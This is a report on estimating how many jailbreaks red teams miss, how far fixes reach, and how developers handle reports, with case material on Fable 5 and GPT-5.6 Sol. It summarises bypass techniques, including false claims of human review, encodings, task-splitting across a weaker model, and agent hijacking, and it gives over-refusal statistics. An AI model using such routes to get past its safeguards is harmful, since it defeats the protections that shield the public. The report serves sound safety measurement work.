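No published study appears to apply these estimators to jailbreak reports or to bug-bounty programmes for AI models. The closest work addresses other problems. Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture–recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from its logs. It also cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that compares the findings of several kinds of audit to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. In conventional software, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses data from the Chromium and Firefox browsers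 to study whether people rediscover the same vulnerabilities.

Some AI red-teaming measures describe how varied the discovered failures are, not how many were missed. Wei and colleagues' "coverage score" for their automated attacker is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which it found something. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, measures diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different categories. A tester could score well on both after finding only a tiny share of the failures in each category.

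The argument for using the estimators on AI red teams has four premises:

1. Someone can sort the reports into distinct failures.
2. The testers work independently.
3. The system stays the same while they test it.
4. The testers come across failures in the same proportions as users or attackers will.

If the first three premises hold, repeated findings provide information about the failures testers have not yet found. The fourth is needed only to interpret the Good–Turing estimate as a risk in deployment.

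### Whether reports can be sorted into distinct failures

All three estimators require analysts to recognise when two reports describe the same failure, and what counts as the same failure can completely change the estimate. The indirect prompt injection challenge recorded 8,648 successful attempts after the organisers removed exact duplicates. If each different wording counts as a separate failure, every failure appears once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. If each of the organisers' 27 strategies counts as one failure, and each succeeded at least twice, the estimate is zero.

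An intermediate approach is to count similar attacks as partly the same. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by the building blocks they share, ignoring any that appear in every jailbreak. If two jailbreaks have three building blocks each and share two, they have two of four distinct building blocks in common, so their similarity is 0.5. Together they count as 1.33 jailbreaks instead of two. This is a sensible discount for near-copies, but two jailbreaks can have the same building blocks and work for different reasons, or have none in common and exploit the same weakness.

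False alarms also distort the estimates, because the estimators rely heavily on failures seen once. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an audit of an automated judge on two sets of jailbreak prompts. When the judge marked a model's answer as a successful attack, it was right only about 58% of the time on one set and 60% on the other.

In the earlier example of 100 reports, 20 failures were seen once and eight were seen twice. If ten of the 20 are false alarms, removing them lowers the Good–Turing estimate from 20% to 11% and Chao's estimate of unseen failures from 25 to about six. A team therefore needs to check failures reported only once by hand before using either formula.

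### Whether testers work independently

Red-teamers read the same papers and forums, and they often begin with attacks that worked on earlier models. Bounty programmes add a financial reason to look in the same places. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30 to 40% of submissions to software bounty programmes are duplicates, and that researchers quickly move to new programmes with higher payouts and easier bugs. Shared knowledge and a preference for easy bugs increase the overlap between testers' findings, which makes the estimated total number of failures too low.

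Other features of bounty programmes push the estimate up. Since only the first report usually earns a reward, people have little reason to submit a failure they think someone else has reported. If the organisers also discard any duplicates they receive, most failures will appear to have been found only once. Specialisation also reduces the overlap between testers' findings. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that a researcher's chance of finding further bugs in the same programme falls rapidly, and argues that each additional researcher brings a different combination of skills. If two teams completely divide the system between them, they will have no findings in common, and capture–recapture will give an infinite total.

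Nobody can tell from the overlap alone which of these effects is stronger. Capture–recapture can fail badly when two sources miss the same things, as Theodoro's experiments on agent logs show. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions, with more than 300 actions in each run, and interrupted two logs at the same time. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these two logs alone contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low.

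Theodoro then combined the two logs into one source and compared it with a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agent had acted on. This time the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after Theodoro excluded 23 for technical faults. A developer could copy this design by pooling the findings of teams that share techniques and comparing them with those of a group that works differently. Human experts and a trained attacker model might make a suitable pair.

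However, using different methods does not guarantee independence, because some failures may be hard for both people and programs to find. Theodoro simulated the equivalent problem by making the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state also could not reveal. The 95% interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly wider than before, so a developer who saw only the estimate would not have known that it was unreliable.

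### Whether the system stays the same

Developers often change a system during testing. Suppose the system from the first example has 60 failures and team A finds 30, but the developer fixes 20 of those before team B starts. Team B finds 40% of the remaining 40 failures, which is 16, and four of them are also on team A's list. Capture–recapture gives an estimate of 30 × 16 / 4 = 120 failures, twice the original total and three times the number that remained when team B started.

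The formula for successive hunts allows for fixes, but it assumes that both hunts involve equal effort and skill. If the second team has learned from the first, it may find as many failures in a system that has fewer, and the formula will then give an infinite total. The formula also assumes that fixes only remove failures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that models with the same training can have different weaknesses. Retraining a model to fix one failure could therefore introduce others, and testers may learn little about those from reports on the old version.

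A team can avoid much of this by freezing one version of the model and its safeguards until every tester has finished. This is practical before release but harder for a public bounty programme on a live product, because leaving a serious jailbreak open to get a better estimate would put people at risk.

### Whether testers sample as users or attackers do

The Good–Turing estimate weights each failure by how often testers encounter it. Böhme states that claims about a fuzzed program apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, an estimate from a red team describes what that team would find if it kept testing in the same way.

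Suppose testers have missed a failure that would account for 1% of their successful attacks, but 30% of those by a group of attackers who favour the technique that exposes it. An accurate Good–Turing estimate would then give a 1% chance that the testers' next report is new, while the chance that the attackers' next successful attack exploits the missed failure is 30%. The estimate also ignores severity, so it counts a minor jailbreak the same as one that helps with building a weapon.

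Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend basing the estimate on automatic records of what users encounter, because public bug archives usually list each defect once however many people it affected. Sharma and colleagues describe the first bounty programme for Constitutional Classifiers, which received 113 reports. The equivalent records there would show how many participants came across each distinct jailbreak, whether or not they reported it. For a deployed model, a developer could count successful attacks in live traffic. These records would reflect real use much better than a red team's reports, but they would omit every attack the developer's monitoring missed.

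## What it shows when testers find nothing

When testers find no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, however long they searched. A different calculation shows how much a search that finds nothing rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of producing an event, such as the discovery of a universal jailbreak. The chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

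(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule also works for hours of testing. If discoveries come at a constant rate r, the chance of finding none in t hours is e^(−rt), which equals 5% when r is about 3/t.

If testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to three discoveries per 1,000 hours. At that upper limit, people who put in 10,000 hours of similar effort after release would make 30 discoveries on average, though several might be of the same jailbreak. The true rate may be far lower, but even at a thirtieth of the limit, or one discovery per 10,000 hours, they would have a 63% chance of making at least one. To rule out a rate above one per 10,000 hours with 95% confidence, testers would have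 to search for 30,000 hours and find nothing.

### The Bayesian version

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked a related question about safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another s hours? The answer depends on a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability density of r after t hours without failure is t × e^(−rt). Averaging the chance of s more hours without failure, e^(−rs), over this distribution gives

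chance of another s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has survived 1,000 hours of attack has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving another 10,000 is 9%. Both methods give 3/t as the 95% upper limit on the rate.

The uniform prior is pessimistic because it gives high rates as much weight as low ones. A common alternative, proportional to 1/√r, raises the chance of going another 1,000 hours without a failure to 71%, and another 10,000 hours to 30%.

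The conclusion depends much more on whether the prior allows for a system that these testers could never break. Suppose someone gives that a 10% chance, and otherwise assumes an exponential distribution for the discovery rate, with a mean of about one discovery every seven hours. If the testers can break the system, the chance that they find nothing in 1,000 hours is only 0.7%. After 1,000 hours without a discovery, this person should be 94% sure that the testers could never break it.

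The record gives little support for that 10%. Davies reported that by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested. It is safer to assume that the rate is low but not zero, and the uniform prior is a reasonable, if pessimistic, way to estimate it.

### Whether later attackers resemble the testers

Both calculations assume that people attacking the released system find universal jailbreaks at the same hourly rate as the testers. If attackers find them ten times as fast, the 1,000 test hours are equivalent to only 100 attacker hours, and the limit for 10,000 hours rises from 30 discoveries to 300. If attackers are a tenth as fast, the limit drops to three.

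The rule of three also requires a constant success rate, and the rate may not stay constant. In Anthropic's public demo of its Constitutional Classifiers, all four successes came in the last two days. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, the first five days account for about 2,640 hours without a success. Based on those hours, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 1.2 expected successes for the last two days.

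New attack methods can change the rate too. In February 2026, shortly after Anthropic reported its tests of the production classifiers, the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes as the strongest of its kind. Hours of testing without this method are weak evidence of what attackers who have it can find.

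### Turning zero findings into a cost

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard reports the same kind of result as a dollar cost. Testers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,200 in each of the five domains.

Their calculation imagines an attacker who works through FAR.AI's toolkit in random order. Each candidate first goes through the eight-request screen that FAR.AI used in its own tests. Survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time with conventional error rates. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is roughly

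price per attempt × attempts per candidate × (candidates in the pool / expected number that would pass) × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor raises the estimated effort of finding a successful attack when the successful candidates resemble each other. For two equally strong candidates that together count as 1.33, as in the earlier example, the factor is 2/1.33, or 1.5. An attacker drawing at random from a pool of 1,000 with ten working candidates needs the same number of draws on average whether or not those ten are alike, so the factor is better understood as a measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has. Timm and colleagues instead treat it as a measure of search difficulty, reasoning that one slightly larger needle is harder to find than many scattered ones.

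When no candidate works, no correction for redundancy is needed, but the expected number that would pass is zero, so the number an attacker would have to try becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the zero with three, following the rule of three. With 1,000 random candidates, the attacker would then have to try about 333 on average.

They describe the result as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Strictly, it is a lower limit on the average cost, so an individual attacker could spend less. If three in every 1,000 candidates worked, one attacker in ten would find one within 35 tries, for about $1,500.

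The figure is also a poor measure of individual models. Testers found no universal jailbreak for twelve combinations of model and domain, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published floor is $14,200 for all of them, whether or not the attacker skips the eight-request screen. Under the formula, the floor should vary with each model's prices and with the screening, so FAR.AI seems to have applied a common ceiling. We therefore can't tell from the floor whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or than Grok 4.5 in biology.

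Timm and colleagues tested how much their estimates depended on their assumptions. When they changed the screening, the floor stayed between $12,500 and $14,200, while Grok's median cost over the five domains ranged from $120 to $925. The ranking of the models did not change. The length of the confirmation test matters more. When they varied it from 21 to 441 requests, costs rose roughly in proportion. If the floor did too, it would range from about $3,000 to $61,000.

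The zeros themselves are also in some doubt, because FAR.AI had no confirmed jailbreak of a Claude or GPT model on which to check its automated judge. All the confirmed jailbreaks in the hand-labelled answers it used for the check came from Grok and Gemini. Labellers initially marked five answers from GPT-5.5 as jailbreaks that the judge had missed, but they reversed all five labels in a blind second review.

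The most important omission is adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded them because of their cost, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did use them on Fable 5 in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most of the attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes. These successes were on individual requests, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result, but they show that the $14,200 floor leaves out the more promising kind of attack.

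### What the tests before Fable 5's release covered

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a few trusted partners because of that model's hacking abilities. Fable 5 has classifiers that are supposed to detect dangerous requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

When Fable 5 launched, ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the 1,000 hours are an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, and that participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A smaller private bounty covered Fable 5 itself.

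| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step tasks |
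| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | An exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic acknowledged that bounty participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. It also acknowledged that the classifier system on Opus 4.8 was similar but not identical to the one on Fable 5, because one component reads the internal activity of the model it guards. The rule of three's upper limit of three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours therefore applies to restricted attackers on a closely related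 system. For Fable 5 itself, the private bounty gives an upper limit of three successes per 2,000 submissions.

The UK AI Security Institute's result is harder to classify. Its jailbreak worked on single questions in domains such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it did not reliably get the model through long tasks, so it was not universal by Anthropic's definition. It might have met FAR.AI's threshold, which applies to single requests, but the published summary does not include a success rate. The Institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 came out, and warned that the time it had taken did not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

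Anthropic had modest expectations for the classifiers. It wrote that they should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would update them if a universal jailbreak became public.

### From release to redeployment

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and published screenshots of its supposed answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also said that Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, but that this did not disable the separate classifiers.

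A second report had far greater consequences. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the US government responded with an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the directive as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

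Accounts of the dispute differ. CNAS writes that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the finding and trained a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

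### How serious the bypass was

Some observers took these events as evidence that the safeguards had failed. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. 0DIN said that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on the first day, and called this a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short. By the same count, however, 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The total is also a poor measure of risk without the severity of each jailbreak.

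Others denied that Amazon's researchers had bypassed anything. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told The Atlantic that Fable 5 refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it, after which some manual steps followed. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, she called this "the model working as intended" and said Anthropic was not paying her for her opinion.

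Anthropic classed the technique as a minor jailbreak that gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities.

In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which is the detail hardest to reconcile with Moussouris's view. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, so this output was a failure under the company's own policy. It was probably not a dangerous one, because every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. That is strong evidence about this exploit, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have achieved on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and that US government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards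 were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic claimed at launch only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and neither Pliny's screenshots nor Amazon's report contradicts that. Testers had already found narrower jailbreaks before release. Judging by the published descriptions, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak went further than Amazon's, since it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic had disclosed the Institute's jailbreak on launch day, three days before the directive.

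### What testers have found since

No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 appears to have been publicly confirmed. On June 30, Anthropic stated that nobody had discovered one. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, dated September 1, makes the narrower claim that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of either version. Severity depends partly on how easy a jailbreak is to discover, so a universal jailbreak that a trusted tester kept confidential might not be rated critical.

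The tests of Fable 5.1 were also fairly short. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as one every 25 hours. Its testers did produce working exploits in four sessions. They split the task into requests that each looked harmless, and a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic did not count these as jailbreaks because its policy allows each request on its own, and it expects weaker models could do as well unaided. A search for universal jailbreaks would miss this route even if it mattered.

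Anthropic does not list the UK AI Security Institute among the external testers of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the Institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. The absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring without testing by the Institute, which had broken every earlier system it tested.

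Fable 5 has also changed since FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. On August 7, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless questions, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in biology therefore applies to the older, stricter safeguards.

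## How often reported failures are fixed, and how far a fix reaches

Finding a failure reduces risk only if the developer acts on it. The fix rate is the share of findings for which the developer deploys a change meant to stop them. Someone then has to check that the change stops the reported attack. Fix reach is how far the change also stops unreported variants and related attacks.

The number of unreported failures each fix also stops can matter more than the share of reported failures that are fixed. In this report's first example, a model had 200 failures, testers found 80, and 45 of the developer's 60 fixes worked, which left 155 failures. Fixing all 80 reported failures would have left 120. But if each of the 45 working fixes had also stopped two unreported failures, only 65 would have remained.

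Very little public data exists on how often reported AI failures are fixed or how far those fixes reach. The most specific fix rates come from a company that sells security tests, and they cover products built on language models rather than the models themselves.

### Fix rates in applications built on language models

Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a customer's software. Its *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that customers had fixed 21% of the serious findings in applications that use language models, compared with 69% of serious findings in software of all kinds. A year later, Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) put the share for language-model applications at 38.4%, still the lowest of any type of software. The share for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%.

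Over the same year, the median time to fix a serious AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days. Joe Brinkley, who directs Cobalt's offensive security research, thinks teams began with the easy fixes and have now moved on to problems that require a new architecture, a vendor's help or retraining. That could raise the median even if nobody became slower. Suppose customers fix 21 findings out of 100 in one year. The next year they fix 21 similar ones just as fast, plus 17 harder ones that take months. The median for all 38 is then close to the slowest of the 21 easy fixes. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

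The fix rate is low partly because customers can't fix some flaws themselves. Prompt injection accounts for 37.6% of Cobalt's AI findings, and a company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google can't retrain it. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollman attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, and suggests blocking the models' access to data instead of waiting for vendors. It is unclear whether Cobalt counts a finding as fixed once a customer has done this. If not, the 38.4% fix rate understates how much risk customers have removed.

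A fix rate can also look low because customers have had little time to fix recent findings. If customers fix half of their outstanding findings every 100 days, they will have fixed 34% of a batch reported 60 days ago and 88% of a batch reported 300 days ago. If Cobalt's AI findings are newer on average than its other findings, some of the gap between their fix rates would disappear with time. In practice, the fastest organisations fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest take 249 days.

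Cobalt sells testing and recommends more of it, so it has an interest in these numbers. But they come from its records of tests at more than 2,700 organisations, which an outside firm, the Cyentia Institute, analysed. These records are better evidence than a survey. When Cobalt surveyed executives, 57% thought their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of the people doing the repairs agreed.

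Bug-bounty companies mostly publish the number of reports. HackerOne received 540% more valid reports of prompt injection in 2025 than in the year before. HackerOne's *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* attributes the resulting backlog to slow manual processing. Neither the increase in reports nor the backlog shows what share of failures is fixed. If reports increase 6.4 times and customers keep fixing half of them, the number left unfixed also increases 6.4 times. Something similar seems to be happening in software generally. HackerOne (2026) reports that customers have become 61% faster at resolving critical vulnerabilities over two years, while the number of confirmed findings waiting for a fix has risen by 131%.

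In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 86% of the flaws planted in open-source programs and patched 68%, according to Aggarwal and Singh. If they patched only flaws they had found, they fixed 79% of those. Fixes to conventional software are easy to check, because a patch changes particular lines of code and a test can confirm that the input that used to trigger the flaw no longer does. The weakness behind a jailbreak has no such location in a language model, and a new wording may work even if the old one no longer does.

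### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

For the models themselves, the best information comes from accounts of work with government testers. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. The testers first thought other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking of the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The fix was probably quicker because the attack depended on ordinary software flaws.

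The UK AI Security Institute spent the same summer attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI "triaged" more than a dozen of the Institute's reports, meaning that staff assessed them and decided how to respond. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to a fix. The Institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

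Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives no counts either, but it shows that responses can differ in scope. Testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched this. Another jailbreak hid harmful exchanges behind an encoding, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A fix rate would count these two responses equally. In a third case, an automated system turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

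OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains the strongest claim about a fix rate. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated all of their findings before launch. The card doesn't give the number of findings. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests, although OpenAI strengthened the system after each one. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

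The Institute's expectation is the best available evidence that a developer can fix a very high share of reported failures and still leave many related ones open. The Institute had advantages that attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. Without these advantages, attackers could still find the same jailbreaks, but would need longer.

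OpenAI has published one clear before-and-after test of a fix. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely impaired the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added mitigations. This is good evidence that the mitigations stop that jailbreak. To measure how well they stop other jailbreaks, OpenAI would have to repeat the search against the improved safeguards with a similar amount of computing time and publish the best new result.

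Outsiders can't always verify a fix, even for the reported failure. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed version of GPT-5.5 prevented the Institute from verifying OpenAI's final safeguards. For Fable 5, the figure of more than 99% for the classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report comes from Anthropic itself and covers only the reported technique.

No leading AI developer appears to publish how many failures are reported to it, how many it has fixed and how long the fixes took. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate a fix rate for jailbreaks.

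### Failures that never reach a developer

Any published fix rate would also leave out failures that researchers never manage to report. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. They wrote that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta either excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no such programme.

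In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google tells users to flag bad answers inside the product, where they can label an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it. Google's reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

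Channels for reporting failures often require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from discussing their findings without the company's consent, even after a fix. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. These terms keep dangerous techniques away from attackers, but they also stop researchers from saying publicly that a fix failed. They leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

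The developers also decide for themselves how serious a report is. Gleave's organisation tests models for several of them before release and has personal contacts at others, but he says the developers still dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is part of the reason, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this fear has led a company to ignore a report, and they describe the process only from the reporters' side.

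*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had identified many of the same gaps. It proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a shared organisation to pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. Some of this has begun. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks that requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers share their findings with other vendors. In July 2026 a group of universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, the American centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

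Obstacles to reporting would inflate a developer's own fix rate. Suppose outside researchers find 100 jailbreaks. Fifty reach the right team, which accepts 40 as valid and fixes 36. The developer can truthfully report fixing 90% of accepted findings, though it fixed only 36% of the jailbreaks researchers found.

### What different kinds of fix can reach

The quickest fix is a filter that blocks a known prompt. Hardly anyone else will type the same text, so the filter rarely blocks legitimate users, but it also stops almost no other attacks. When Timm and colleagues reworded public techniques, the underlying mechanisms often still worked on Grok and Gemini.

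Retraining a classifier can reach further, because the classifier learns from many examples and can recognise attacks it hasn't seen. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues gave several defences one or a few examples of each jailbreak strategy, and used a language model to generate many similar attacks for the defences to learn from. With just one example per strategy, the best defence, a retrained input classifier, reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. For attacks that differed more from the examples, the reduction was more than 15-fold. If the attacks had originally worked 60% of the time, their success rates would fall below 0.25% and 4% respectively. A single report can therefore protect against many variants, although the protection weakens as attacks become less similar to the reported one.

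How many attacks a classifier stops depends on how much harmless traffic its developer is willing to block. If 100 of a million biology conversations used variants of a reported jailbreak, a narrow classifier might stop 60 of them and block 200 harmless conversations, while a broad one might stop 90 and block 10,000. The broad classifier would block about 330 more harmless conversations for each additional attack it stopped. That may be a good tradeoff for an attack that could help someone make a pathogen, but a terrible one for most other failures.

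Anthropic took the broad approach when it launched Fable 5, deliberately blocking almost all biology questions. Narrowing the classifier afterwards took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the rules separating permitted from forbidden content, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It did this to reduce false alarms, not to fix a reported jailbreak. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but it did not publish whether the change had weakened protection against disguised ones, or by how much.

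A second check can make a broad classifier's false alarms less disruptive. In GPT-5.6 Sol, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can pause an answer while a separate system decides whether the content is harmful. A false alarm then causes a short delay instead of a refusal. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter cyber safeguards hinder some legitimate users, who can retry their requests on a less capable model.

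Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. This may work in settings that no one thought to filter, but the model may become too cautious. OpenAI's biology tests of successive models, without the separate classifiers, show how the two kinds of error have moved:

| Model | Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
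|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of the four models but wrongly refused 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused only 1%, but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous requests, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.4. A model can still improve on both safety and wrong refusals, since GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 in all three columns.

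Removing a tool or a permission is the most dependable way to block new variants of an attack, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. An agent that can't send email can't leak a file by email, however an attacker words the injection. But the fix prevents only the harm that required the tool, and the attacker may still get the agent to publish the file on a web page. Every legitimate user also loses the function, unless developers keep the permission for users they have vetted, as OpenAI does for some sensitive work in biology and cybersecurity.

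### Measuring reach by the time to the next failure

One way to measure the reach of a fix is to let testers search again and see how much longer they take. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), with a classifier meant to reject story continuations that injured someone. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Before this training, a contractor needed about 20 minutes to find a new miss, or 13 minutes with a software tool. Afterwards it took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. The training did not make the classifier worse on ordinary text.

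The fixes reached well beyond the reported examples, since they halved the rate at which the contractors found new ones. But an attacker willing to spend twice as long could still expect to find as many as before.

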